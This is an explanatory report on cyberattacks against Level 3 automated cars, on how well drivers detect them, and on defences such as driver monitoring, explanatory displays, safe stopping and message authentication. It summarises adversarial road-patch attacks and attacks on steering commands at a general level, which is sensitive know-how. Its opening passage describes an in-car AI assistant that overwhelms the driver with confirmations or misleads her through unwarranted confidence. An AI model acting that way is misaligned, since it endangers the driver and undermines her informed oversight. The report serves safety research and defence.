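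One of 15 threats adapted from a list by OWASP, a software security organisation, is that the assistant asks for more confirmations than the driver can handle. This can happen because the assistant is too cautious or because an attacker has manipulated the information it receives. The driver begins to give hurried or inconsistent answers, which the assistant treats as her real preferences. For example, a driver who has just said yes to a detour, a charging stop and a new arrival time may also say yes when the assistant asks whether she is ready to take over. This resembles alarm fatigue, except that her careless answers can also change how the car drives.

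Another threat is persuasion. People who trust an assistant question it less, so its confidence and emphasis can shape what they believe. An unexplained warning symbol might make the driver look up. If a voice calmly adds that the symbol is a known display glitch, she may go back to her film. An attacker could choose such wording deliberately, but an assistant could also mislead her by sounding more certain than it should. The fixed rules might not catch either problem, because they only check whether a proposed manoeuvre is safe.

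Eslami and Yu propose these threats and judge their severity themselves, without testing them on drivers, so the evidence for attacks through conversation is much weaker than the evidence that ransomware distracts people. In the experiments by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, people who had little time to decide tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car suggested. If the same is true of spoken advice, a misleading assistant would have more influence in the minutes before an emergency than during it.

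An assistant's spoken messages can be too long even when they are true. At about 150 words a minute, a 15-word explanation takes six seconds, and the UN's usual minimum for a takeover is ten seconds. A driver who listens to the whole explanation before looking up may have only four seconds left to understand the traffic.

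## Sensor attacks and silent failures that the driver does not notice

Even a false warning may make the driver look up, but during a silent failure nothing prompts her to, so she keeps watching her film while the car steers using incorrect information about the road.

### How an error stays silent

Suppose someone has tampered with the road surface ahead of the roadworks. The camera delivers a sharp image, but the lane-detection software places the lane lines too far to the left, and the car accurately follows this false lane. Every component works, so the self-checks find no fault and the car issues no takeover request. Only the driver could still correct the error, but the rules allow her to look away from the road.

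Worn paint or low sun could start the same sequence without an attacker, but an attacker can choose the place and design the pattern. Researchers call such a pattern an adversarial example, meaning an input that people read normally but a neural network misreads.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a road patch designed to look like a dirty repair. The patch leaves the real lane lines visible but shifts the lines that the software detects. It was designed to attack the December 2019 version of OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. In 80 simulated attacks based on recorded drives in California, the car left its lane at least 97.5% of the time, after about 0.9 seconds on average.

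They also tested the consequences in a real Toyota Camry at 45 km/h, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane departure warning did not go off because it used the same lane detection as the steering. The forward collision warning came on in five runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brakes never came on.

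For safety reasons, Sato and colleagues fed false lane positions directly into the Camry's software instead of laying a patch on the road. They tested printed patches separately, on a miniature road with a stationary camera. They therefore showed that each part of the attack works, but did not demonstrate the whole attack on a moving car. The silent lane departure warning still shows that an extra alarm adds little if it relies on the same mistaken measurement.

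### When Level 3 makes it worse

How much it helps to have a driver watching the road depends mainly on how fast the error develops, so Level 3 adds most to the danger when errors are slow and silent. Sato and colleagues counted a car as leaving a motorway lane once it had moved 0.735 metres sideways. If a small error pushes the car sideways at 0.2 metres a second, this takes 3.7 seconds. A Level 2 driver with her eyes on the road has a fair chance of correcting the drift in that time, while a Level 3 driver watching a film may not notice it.

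With the road patch, the car left its lane in 0.9 seconds. Sato and colleagues assumed that an alert driver needs 2.5 seconds to react. That estimate may be too long for someone already holding the wheel, but even the professional test drivers in California averaged 1.14 seconds. An attack this fast would probably take the car out of its lane before most drivers could react, at Level 2 or Level 3. A watching driver might still avoid a crash if the next lane is empty.

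Level 2 drivers also don't always use the time they have to react. Some drivers on the Swedish test track hit an obstacle while looking straight at it. Level 3 doesn't require drivers to watch the road, so it removes a human check that was already unreliable.

Some well-known attacks hardly apply to Level 3 as the UN rules first defined it, for use on motorways. Researchers often study altered stop signs, for example, but motorways don't have them. A Level 3 car may also compare its camera data with radar, laser sensors or a map. If they disagree, the car can issue a takeover request, which turns the silent failure into an ordinary takeover. This works only if the other source contains the missing information, and radar, for instance, can't detect painted lines.

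Attackers also have less need to disguise an attack at Level 3. Sato and colleagues put much of their effort into making the patch look innocent, so that a supervising driver wouldn't take over as a precaution. A driver who isn't watching the road won't see even a crude pattern. Other people on the road still might, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which presents an attack on traffic signs, notes that road users are likely to notice a covered sign eventually.

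### Old attacks and current systems

Before the dirty patch, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane on a road without lane lines. Sato and colleagues found that similar painted lines worked much less well where the road had real lines. The dirty patch and the sticker attack are both several years old and targeted an earlier generation of software.

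Attacks don't always work on software they weren't designed for. When Sato and colleagues tried patches designed for one version of OpenPilot on two others, the success rate averaged 63%. They couldn't test Tesla's or General Motors' systems because the software was not public. A patch designed in 2020 might therefore have little effect on a current car, although an attacker with access to that car could design a new patch.

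Sign-recognition models are still vulnerable to attack. *The Outline of Deception* describes even the most advanced as "inevitably prone to misjudgment" when they are given adversarial examples, and *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents another new attack. But fooling a recognition model is easier than making a complete car do something dangerous, because the car captures many images of the sign as it approaches and may have other sources of information. None of these results shows how often a Level 3 car on sale would fail.

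### Do people recognise an attack?

Sato and colleagues asked 100 people online to imagine that the car was steering itself, then showed them still images of the road ahead. The last image came from about a second before the car would leave its lane, just before the patch took effect. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over. Fewer than 20% said they would do so 2.5 seconds or more before the car left its lane, when an average driver would still have had time to react. The two less visible patterns worried people no more than a clean repair patch did.

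The survey accepted only people willing to leave the automation on when the road was clear, so it probably left out the most cautious drivers. But the participants were looking straight at the road and had been asked to judge its surface, while a driver watching a film would do neither. Their answers were sensible given what they knew, since a driver who took over at every dirty repair would hardly use the automation.

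In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 American car owners a normal and an altered stop sign, and a road with and without the dirty patch. Participants rated how clearly they themselves could recognise the sign or lane lines, and how well they thought the car's AI would recognise them.

People could tell the altered images from the normal ones. They expected the AI to have more trouble than they did with the altered stop sign, but not with the dirty road, where they could still see the lane lines. They also rated the AI as more likely to drive safely past the dirty patch than past the altered sign. In the simulated drives they watched afterwards, the car overshot the stop sign, but the dirty patch sent it into an oncoming truck.

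A likely explanation is that people judge what is difficult for the car by what is difficult for them. This usually works for fog, which hampers both, but an adversarial example is designed to be difficult for the car while looking ordinary to the driver.

After the videos, participants wanted to take over in both situations, especially on the dirty road. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would have acted in time, because they had already seen the dirty-road video end in a crash. Most did not suspect an attack, and some thought the patch was ice or water. Failing to suspect an attack matters less than overestimating the AI, since a driver can steer away from a truck without knowing why the car is heading for it. The survey was framed around Level 3, but participants were told before the videos that they had to supervise the car.

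### Taking over at an altered stop sign

In *Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 89 participants wearing virtual-reality headsets rode through three junctions in an automated car that they could take over. The car stopped at a normal stop sign and a dirty one, then drove past a sign altered by one of several published methods. Only 42% took over at the altered sign.

Afterwards, 64% correctly reported that the car had behaved abnormally at the third junction. Some of them must have realised this too late or decided not to intervene. The car's braking may have contributed. By default it braked at 10 m/s², close to an emergency stop, so at 48 km/h it began to brake only about nine metres before a sign. A participant who waited to see whether it would brake again had about 0.7 seconds to react before the car reached the sign. A real car normally brakes earlier and more gently, so a watching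 driver would notice the missing deceleration sooner.

People looked longest at signs with a pattern projected onto them, but only 52% took over there, compared with 81% at signs with a false shadow. Both figures are higher than the overall takeover rate of 42%, so they probably include later drives. Even so, the results suggest that looking at an odd sign and deciding that the car will misread it are separate steps.

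Ma and colleagues then taught the participants about adversarial attacks, using examples that did not appear in the drives, and had them repeat the ride. The share who took over rose to 64%. The researchers credit the teaching, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it, because no comparison group repeated the ride without the lesson and everyone had already seen the car run the third sign. In an earlier trial with eight people and no teaching, many became more cautious at the next junction after the car had failed to stop.

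Participants used handheld controllers, met no other traffic and had no non-driving task. The experiment therefore tested people who were watching the road, although the researchers present it as relevant to Level 3. A driver watching a film would probably do worse.

### Noticing without intervening

Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, found an even wider gap between noticing and acting. Twenty people each made four simulator drives of about four minutes, with a different attack near the end of each. They did not know the study was about cyberattacks. The thesis describes a Level 2 car whose drivers had to monitor the road, although Ban and Jeon's summary places the work at Level 3.

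| Attack | Noticed it | Stopped the car | Noticed it but did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light flashing across the windscreen | 19 of 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Stop sign altered with stickers | 15 of 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Instrument panel going black repeatedly | 19 of 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Traffic lights changing every two seconds | 19 of 20 | 14 | 6 |

Drivers noticed the attack in 72 of the 80 drives but stopped in only 37. Lack of time can't explain all of the failures to stop, because seven drivers didn't stop even when the bright light flashed for about 30 seconds before the car reached a road worker. Attacks accounted for 75% of the collisions in the experiment.

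The measure of noticing was generous, because participants picked from a list of unusual events after each drive, which is easier than spotting a problem unprompted. Aliebrahimi also treated a complete stop as the safest response to every attack. This makes sense for a car with blinded sensors but is debatable for a flickering instrument panel, since the car was still driving normally.

The stop sign results show that a driver doesn't need to recognise an attack to respond well. Of the 15 people who noticed the stickers, seven stopped, and so did three of the five who didn't notice them. The groups are too small to compare, but those three presumably saw a stop sign and stopped. Drivers can correct this kind of error by following the traffic rules, but only if they are watching the road, however much they know about cybersecurity.

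### What a non-driving task takes away

Ban and Jeon's experiment in a Level 4 simulator shows how much drivers miss when they are busy. The car travelled at 55 mph (89 km/h). One group of 15 people had no task, another typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a spoken word game. After nearly two minutes, a message about an attack appeared on the centre screen with a two-second beep, and participants had to press a pedal.

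Drivers without a task responded in 3.79 seconds on average, those typing in 4.57 seconds, and those typing while playing a word game in 4.62 seconds. The extra 0.8 seconds for typing corresponds to about 19 metres of travel. The word game added almost no further delay, perhaps because the laptop already occupied the eyes and hands. Drivers responded no faster to attacks that seemed to affect safety, such as a false speed reading, than to a wrong name on the screen.

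The effect on awareness was much larger. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the road, participants with no task scored 84 out of 100. Those who were typing scored 29, and those doing both tasks scored 30. After the alert, both task groups spent more of their time looking at the laptop than the group without a task, and those with two tasks looked at it most.

Before the attack, both task groups unexpectedly looked at the road for longer than the group with no task. After the alert, people who were only typing spent a larger share of their time looking at the road than those with no task. Since their awareness scores were so low, time spent looking at the road is a poor guide to what these drivers understood.

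The attacks changed only what the screen showed, so the experiment couldn't test whether drivers would prevent a collision. Every attack also gave drivers a noticeable sign. The 4.6 seconds are counted from a beep, which a silent failure does not produce, and a driver who can answer fewer than a third of the questions about the road is unlikely to notice the error without a warning.

### Feeling the error through the steering wheel

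A driver can sometimes feel a silent error before she sees it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. In one, both applied force to the wheel continuously. In the other, the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and it resumed steering after she let go.

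The study is broadly about meaningful human control, the principle that an automated system should respond to human reasons and that responsibility for its actions should be traceable to someone. Twenty-four drivers in a Level 2 simulator overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h. In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

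Drivers reacted much faster when they shared the steering with the car, by 1.33 standard deviations. Their minimum time to collision was also somewhat longer, by 0.35 standard deviations. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues measured it. With shared steering, they counted a reaction as soon as driver and car pushed against each other. This could happen before the driver had noticed anything, if the car turned against her while she was already steering.

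On the Swedish test track, by contrast, keeping hands on the wheel made no significant difference to when drivers steered around an obstacle. The two results are compatible because the Swedish drivers only held the wheel while the car continued straight ahead, so they had nothing unusual to feel. In the shared-steering experiment, drivers were already steering, and the wheel pulled towards the motorcyclist.

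A Level 3 driver with her hands on a tablet gets no such signal. Shared steering can't solve this problem without giving up what Level 3 offers. The times in the experiment were also favourable because George and colleagues had warned the drivers that the car might fail, and it then failed in all eight automated drives.

Slower reactions were associated with a slightly stronger feeling of having sufficient control, so a driver's feeling of control is weak evidence that she would correct a silent failure in time. The feeling may be stronger because a late correction has to be larger, which makes the driver feel that she has done more.

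### Attacks timed to human reaction limits

An attacker who can't avoid detection may only need to act faster than the driver. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, tested this idea on OpenPilot in a simulator. Their attack changes the car's commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes, not its view of the road, and keeps each command within the limits the software accepts. It waits until a small wrong command would be most dangerous, such as when the car is already close to the edge of its lane.

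Out of 1,440 simulated attacks, 1,201 (83.4%) led to a hazard and 641 (44.5%) to a collision. All but four of the hazards occurred without any warning. A hazard could be following too closely or stopping for no reason, so the 83.4% figure overstates the physical harm. The lane-keeping was also poor without an attack, and the car often crossed the lane lines.

Zhou and colleagues used a program in place of human drivers. It responded exactly 2.5 seconds after either an alarm or a change in speed, braking or steering beyond a set limit. It didn't simulate watching the road, so it couldn't detect that the car was getting too close to the one ahead.

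Steering attacks led to a hazard after about 1.4 seconds on average, well before the simulated driver could act. Real reaction times vary, and on the log-normal curve for people watching video in urgent situations, about 30% would begin to act within 1.4 seconds. But those people had received a takeover request, and getting the car back under control takes longer than beginning to steer.

The simulated driver did far worse against the acceleration attacks that left it more time to react. When the attacks exceeded the set limits, hazards took 3.3 seconds to develop, and the driver prevented them in 83% of runs. When the attacks stayed within the limits, hazards took 5 seconds to develop, but the driver prevented only one, because these attacks produced none of the signals it could detect.

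The simulation models a Level 2 driver poorly. In the recordings from ordinary roads, many drivers took over without being asked to as they gained on the vehicle ahead. A real driver supervising the car would probably have stopped some of the slower attacks, so the simulation can't show that an alert person would fail.

The model fits a Level 3 driver better, since she may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. But the assumption that she responds after exactly 2.5 seconds is probably too optimistic, because she first has to put down the tablet and understand the traffic. Intervening can also cause harm. In two-thirds of the runs with the more obvious acceleration attack, the simulated driver's response created a new hazard, for example by stopping the car in its lane.

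Zhou and colleagues recommend automatically checking commands just before they reach the steering, accelerator and brakes. Such a check would have to account for the car's position as well as the size of the command, because a slight turn that is harmless in the middle of a lane can be dangerous beside a barrier.

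## Driver monitoring, explanations and safe stopping as defences

An automatic check on steering commands works even if the driver is asleep, but other defences depend on her attention. A driver monitoring system estimates whether she could take over, while explanations and displays are meant to show her what the car has misread. What the car can do by itself matters when these defences fail.

### What a driver monitor measures

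Most driver monitors use a small infrared camera near the steering column or instruments, with infrared lamps so that it works in the dark and through many sunglasses. Software locates the eyes, nose and mouth in each image and calculates which way the head is turned. Estimating gaze takes more precision. The software measures the offset between the centre of the pupil and the lamps' bright reflection on the cornea, which changes as the eye moves. It converts this offset into a line of sight and matches it to part of the cabin, such as the windscreen or a mirror.

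If the camera can't detect the driver's pupils, the software has only the position of her head to go on, and it will miss a driver who keeps her face forward but lowers her eyes to a phone. A driver reading a tablet in her lap may bend so far that the camera can't detect her eyes at all. Both postures are more likely at Level 3, where the driver may look away for as long as she likes.

The usual measure of drowsiness is the share of time, often over a minute, that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Averaging over a minute prevents ordinary blinks from setting off an alarm, but it delays the alarm. With a threshold of 15%, a driver who had been wide awake would have to keep her eyes closed for nine seconds to trigger it. A separate rule for single long closures can trigger it sooner.

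A pressure sensor in the seat and a switch in the belt buckle show that someone is sitting there. Some steering wheels measure the turning force from the driver's hands, which can miss a relaxed hand. Others detect the electrical effect of skin on the rim, but can't distinguish a hand that is ready to steer from one that is merely resting. At Level 3 the wheel sensors have little to measure until a takeover request, so until then the car monitors the driver mainly by camera.

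### From measurements to readiness

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as warning a Level 2 driver who has looked away for several seconds. That rule doesn't suit Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away, so the UN rules require only signs that the driver is present and awake. A more advanced monitor would predict how long the driver needs to take over, but even Liang's best model predicted individual takeover times poorly.

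A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver is thinking about it. In Ban and Jeon's experiment, drivers who were typing looked at the road for longer than drivers with no task but knew far less about it. A monitor that counted glances would have wrongly rated the typing drivers as more attentive.

Prompting the driver can make her gaze even less informative. If the car asks her to look at the blocked lane and she does, the camera records the same fixation as if she had noticed the cones herself. Feng points out that a gaze predictor can stay accurate in such an exchange while providing less evidence of what the driver understands. The car could ask her which lane is open, but answering takes some of the attention and time she needs for the manoeuvre.

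In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a more direct sign of understanding by recording the brain activity of 48 drivers in a Level 2 simulator. Drivers who rated their awareness higher had less alpha activity (a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second) towards the back of the head. Neuroscientists associate lower alpha activity there with visual attention. But the link was weak. Awareness, trust and the type of display together accounted for about 5% of the variation in alpha activity. The recordings also required a cap with 32 sensors, and the researchers warn that the signal would be noisy in a real car.

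High average accuracy can hide a monitor's most important errors. Suppose that one driver in 20 is unfit to take over, and that a monitor catches 90% of the unfit drivers but wrongly flags 5% of the fit ones. In 10,000 checks, it misses 50 unfit drivers and sends 925 warnings, 475 of them to fit drivers. It is right 94.75% of the time, while a monitor that judged every driver fit would be right 95% of the time without catching any unfit drivers. Feng therefore wants researchers to report how often a system wrongly predicts that a driver is ready, alongside its average accuracy.

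### How drivers adapt to monitoring

Evidence on how Level 3 owners adapt to monitoring over months is scarce, largely because there are so few of them. Experience at Level 2 suggests that drivers learn how to avoid the system's warnings. Some owners have fitted weights to the wheel to imitate a hand. On the Swedish test track, the reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, but the crashes suggest that drivers could watch the road without having the understanding that this was meant to indicate.

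A Level 3 driver has less reason to cheat the monitor, since she is allowed to watch a film, but she has more reason if she wants to sleep. It is plausible, though untested, that she might also let herself become drowsy because she expects the car to wake her. A good monitor would then encourage the drowsiness it was meant to prevent.

A car that keeps a profile of its driver also has to update it. Feng notes that drivers' habits change and that a software update can alter what the car can do, so a profile that predicted a driver's responses well last year may be wrong now. Feng also describes a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but which left unresolved whether it improved their takeovers. A car that kept its driver talking could therefore improve the monitor's readings without making the driver any better at taking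 over.

### Displays that reveal a silent failure

A display that shows what the car has detected gives the driver a chance to spot errors that the car hasn't detected and so can't warn about. Wang, He and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated head-up display that drew graphics over the road. One version put coloured boxes around the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights that the car had recognised. Another drew the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds as a green line. A third showed both, and a control group saw neither.

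Each driver met six failures on an urban route, and the car gave no warning of any of them. One involved a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The only clues were a missing box or a green line running straight through the hazard.

| Display | Rated awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
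| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and ranged from 2.3 to 7, while trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Showing both kinds of information produced lower awareness than showing the boxes alone, perhaps because it cluttered the view. The trust result is more worrying because drivers rated their trust after each failure, so the green line raised their trust in a car that had just been heading for a hazard.

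Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. In a second analysis, all three displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, which predicted takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after the event, and someone who had just avoided a pedestrian would probably rate it higher than someone who had not. Part of the indirect effect may therefore come from takeovers raising the awareness ratings, rather than from awareness leading to takeovers.

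Daylight and a clear view mattered much more. The odds of taking over were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and drivers had about a second more to spare when the hazard was visible from the start. The researchers say drivers were more vigilant and aware at night, but the awareness ratings they report were slightly lower at night.

The experiment also made success easy. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%, and the researchers counted the hazard as avoided. On average, this happened 1.1 seconds before the car would have collided. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under very hard braking, so some of these drivers would probably have crashed.

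Only 12 people used each display, and all of them had practised with a silent failure beforehand. They were also watching the road, as Level 2 requires. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film would see neither the missing box nor the green line. These displays could help her find the hazard when she looks up after a takeover request, but they do little in a silent failure because nothing prompts her to look up.

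In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues used a Level 3 simulator and varied the type of attack, the car's reliability and whether drivers received explanations. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the attack. This would make sense if an explanation helps only when it exposes the particular error. For example, if a dirty road patch caused the car to steer towards a barrier, a line showing the planned path would reveal the error, whereas a message that the car is "keeping to its lane" would make it harder to notice.

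### What explanations cost the driver

Explanations take effort to absorb. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) showed driving videos online to 340 people, who were each given one of six kinds of explanation or none. Some explanations named only what the car had detected. Others added how the car interpreted it, and the fullest also covered what would happen if the car did not act. Trust and mental workload were both highest with the middle version. People preferred text alone for the two shorter versions and text with speech for the fullest. Nobody in the study had to take over driving, so it did not test whether explanations make drivers safer.

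Koo and colleagues found the same trade-off in a driving experiment, summarised by Avetisyan and colleagues, in which the car braked by itself to avoid an obstacle. Drivers who heard both what the car was doing and why drove most safely afterwards, but they had the highest workload. Those who heard only what it was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked. This suggests that a takeover request should give the reason in a word or two, such as "roadworks", and leave any longer explanation for later. Körber and colleagues found that explaining the cause of a takeover request after the driver had taken over improved understanding without reducing trust.

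Explanations that reveal the car's mistakes can also unsettle people. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three rides of about four minutes each in a Level 4 car that drove safely every time and described its surroundings aloud. On one ride, the descriptions were too vague to expose errors, calling a bicycle a "vehicle", for instance. On the other two, they were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other.

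| Average result | Vague descriptions | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a button for unease or confusion | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors made people more anxious and led them to press the button more often. Vague descriptions did not make them feel significantly safer than specific ones, so these results give little reason to hide mistakes. The urge to take over differed significantly only between the ride with vague descriptions and the ride with many errors.

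These errors did not affect the driving, so the extra anxiety was unnecessary in a narrow sense, but passengers could not know that. Some suspicion is also reasonable when a car misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt unable to, because they "wanted to be sure the vehicle is taking the right decision". At Level 3, such a driver would be better prepared for a silent failure but would also be supervising the car again.

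In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) found that wrong explanations lowered people's ratings of a car's driving ability even when the driving was identical. The effect was larger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous. An attacker who altered only the explanations could therefore damage trust in a sound driving system, much as ransomware on the centre screen can.

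### Stopping without the driver

The minimal risk manoeuvre needs no action from the driver, who may be asleep, ill or absorbed in a film. But it works only if the car has detected a problem and can still brake, steer and sense its surroundings well enough to stop.

Stopping on a motorway is itself hazardous. An approaching driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 200 metres to stop from 130 km/h and about 65 metres from 60 km/h. If the stationary car is just past a bend, a driver approaching at 130 km/h may not see it from 200 metres away. Reaching the hard shoulder is much safer, but the car needs working side and rear sensors to change lanes, so it may be unable to attempt this if it is stopping because its sensors have failed.

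An attacker could also use the safe-stop manoeuvre to stop a car in its lane, either by making the car detect a severe failure or by triggering a takeover request and blocking the driver's response. Doing this to many cars at once would block a motorway without any of them losing control. A car also needs milder responses, such as slowing down or leaving a larger gap while it checks whether a problem is real.

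### Responding to an intrusion automatically

RAIL, a framework described by Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, makes the response proportional to the evidence of trouble. Ten times a second it calculates a risk score from three cues, each scaled from 0 to 1:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3*r*₁)(1 − 0.4*r*₂)(1 − 0.3*r*₃).

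The first cue, *r*₁, measures the difference between the curve the car is driving and the curve it planned. The second, *r*₂, rises as the time to collision shortens. The third, *r*₃, measures how unusual the pattern of laser-sensor readings is compared with normal driving. If someone tampers with the steering near a barrier, the cues might be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The score is then 1 − 0.76 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 0.41.

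Above a threshold of 0.3, RAIL mixes the car's intended action with a safer one:

*u* = (1 − α)*a* + α*ã*.

Here *a* is the intended steering and acceleration, *ã* is the safer version, and α is the weight given to the safer version. The safer version might limit the steering, add some braking or cap the speed. The software learns which of these to use for each pattern of cues, mainly from whether a human had to take over soon afterwards. A human can override the software at any time.

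Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in a driving simulation with two attacks, each lasting five seconds and repeated every 30 seconds. One altered the steering or acceleration commands by up to half their full range. The other created a phantom obstacle four metres ahead in the laser-sensor data. The table compares RAIL with HAIM, the rival system that completed the most trips under attack.

| Outcome | Altered commands: HAIM | Altered commands: RAIL | Phantom obstacle: HAIM | Phantom obstacle: RAIL |
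|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip completed | 62% | 68% | 77% | 80% |
| Human took over | 74% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| Attack caused a collision or road departure | 65% | 34% | 20% | 11% |

The drop in takeovers is the most relevant result for Level 3, because it means absorbed drivers would have to take over less often. But altered commands still led to a takeover in more than a third of trips, and to a collision or road departure in about as many. The experiment did not test drivers who had been looking away, who would presumably have rescued the car less often.

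RAIL also drove far less safely than a person when nobody was attacking it. It completed 85% of trips, with 0.75 collisions or lane departures per trip, while a human expert completed all of them, with 0.03. In a second simulator it completed 41%. The conference version, *RAIL* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026), describes its success as "expert-level", which these earlier figures don't support. Average speed in the main simulation was about 23 km/h, so the results are weak evidence of how RAIL would drive on a motorway.

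In the test, RAIL could correct the attacker's altered commands because they were changed before they reached it. An attacker who reached the network between RAIL and the steering would bypass the correction, so Zhou and colleagues recommended checking commands at the last possible point.

A dirty road patch would be a harder test than either of these attacks. The laser-sensor readings would look normal. If the planned curve came from an independent map, the car's drift would show up as a mismatch. If it came from the deceived camera, the car would be following its plan perfectly, and only the time-to-collision cue would rise. That cue would have to reach 0.75 to cross the threshold alone. Under RAIL's formula, this happens when the time to collision falls below about 0.29 of a time scale that the designer sets. With a scale of three seconds, the response would begin less than 0.9 seconds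 before impact.

### Authenticating safety messages

Control units in a car exchange messages over shared networks. On the most common type, the Controller Area Network, a basic message carries a label for its content but no proof of who sent it. A compromised unit can therefore send a false takeover request that the others can't distinguish from a real one.

Message authentication lets the receiver check that a message is genuine. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a cryptographic tag from the message and a running counter. The sender attaches the tag to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags don't match. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying a recording of a genuine request on an empty road.

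Engineers often shorten tags to fit them into short messages. An attacker who guesses a 24-bit tag at random succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts. At 100 attempts a second, a correct guess takes about two days on average, which is safe enough if the receiver counts the failures and raises an alarm.

Authentication shows where a message came from, but not whether it is true. If tampered road markings cause a camera unit to calculate the wrong lane position, for example, the unit will still send that position with a valid tag. Authentication also cannot stop an attacker from blocking a takeover request. To guard against this, the automated driving system could send an authenticated "no request" message several times a second to a separate warning unit with its own speaker. If the messages stopped, the unit would sound an alarm, so a driver watching a film would be alerted even if the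 takeover request were blocked.

### When the monitor or the display is compromised

All of these defences use information that an attacker might control, and they fail in different ways.

| Defence | Compromised driver monitor | Compromised display |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | A sleeping driver may pass as ready, or a ready one may get constant warnings | Measurements stay correct, but visual warnings may not reach the driver |
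| Explanations and displays | Little effect, unless their timing depends on the driver's gaze | False boxes, paths or reasons mislead the driver |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | May not start if false signals show that the driver has taken over | Still starts if the driver doesn't respond |
| RAIL | Still corrects the driving, but can't tell whether anyone is fit to override it | Still corrects the driving, but has no cue for a false display |
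| Message authentication | Rejects forged monitor messages, but accepts false ones from the compromised monitor | Rejects forged messages to the display, but can't stop a compromised screen from showing something else |

The most dangerous case is a minimal risk manoeuvre with a compromised driver monitor. Under the UN rules, a driver can take control just by holding the wheel if the car confirms that they are attentive. If an attacker falsifies both the grip and attention signals during a takeover request, the automation could switch off with nobody driving. A compromised display is usually less serious, because the car can stop even if the driver never saw the request.

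Designers can reduce the danger by requiring more evidence that the driver is ready than that she is not. Any one sensor could be enough to show that she is not ready, while the car could require two independent sensors, such as the camera and a measurement of steering force, before it accepts that she is. If each sensor wrongly shows a ready driver once in 100 cases, and their errors are independent, both do so once in 10,000. However, the car would make more needless stops. The calculation also fails if both sensors report through the same computer and the attacker controls it.

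The practical way to protect against a blocked display is to send the takeover request through more than one channel. If ransomware covers the picture of hands on a wheel, a seat on a separate circuit can still vibrate to alert the driver. A physical warning also gives the driver a signal to trust when the screen doesn't match what the car is doing.

### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

The safety argument for skipping Level 3 is that nobody can stop watching the road and still be ready to drive within seconds. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, reached a similar conclusion around 2013, after employees testing a motorway system stopped paying attention and some dozed off. It gave up on handing control back to a driver and concentrated on cars that don't need one. However, those employees were supposed to be watching the road, so their lapses are at least as much evidence against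 Level 2 as against Level 3.

The carmakers now retreating from Level 3 are doing so mainly for commercial reasons. According to 凤凰网, Level 3 shifts part of the responsibility from the driver to the carmaker, which then has to pay for more testing of rare situations and accept more legal risk. The same report cites a forecast by the consultancy Capgemini that the driver assistance market will grow from $24 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in the early 2030s. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes an industry turning to "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. Meanwhile, Autohaus reports that robotaxis, which have no driver to fall back on, are advancing.

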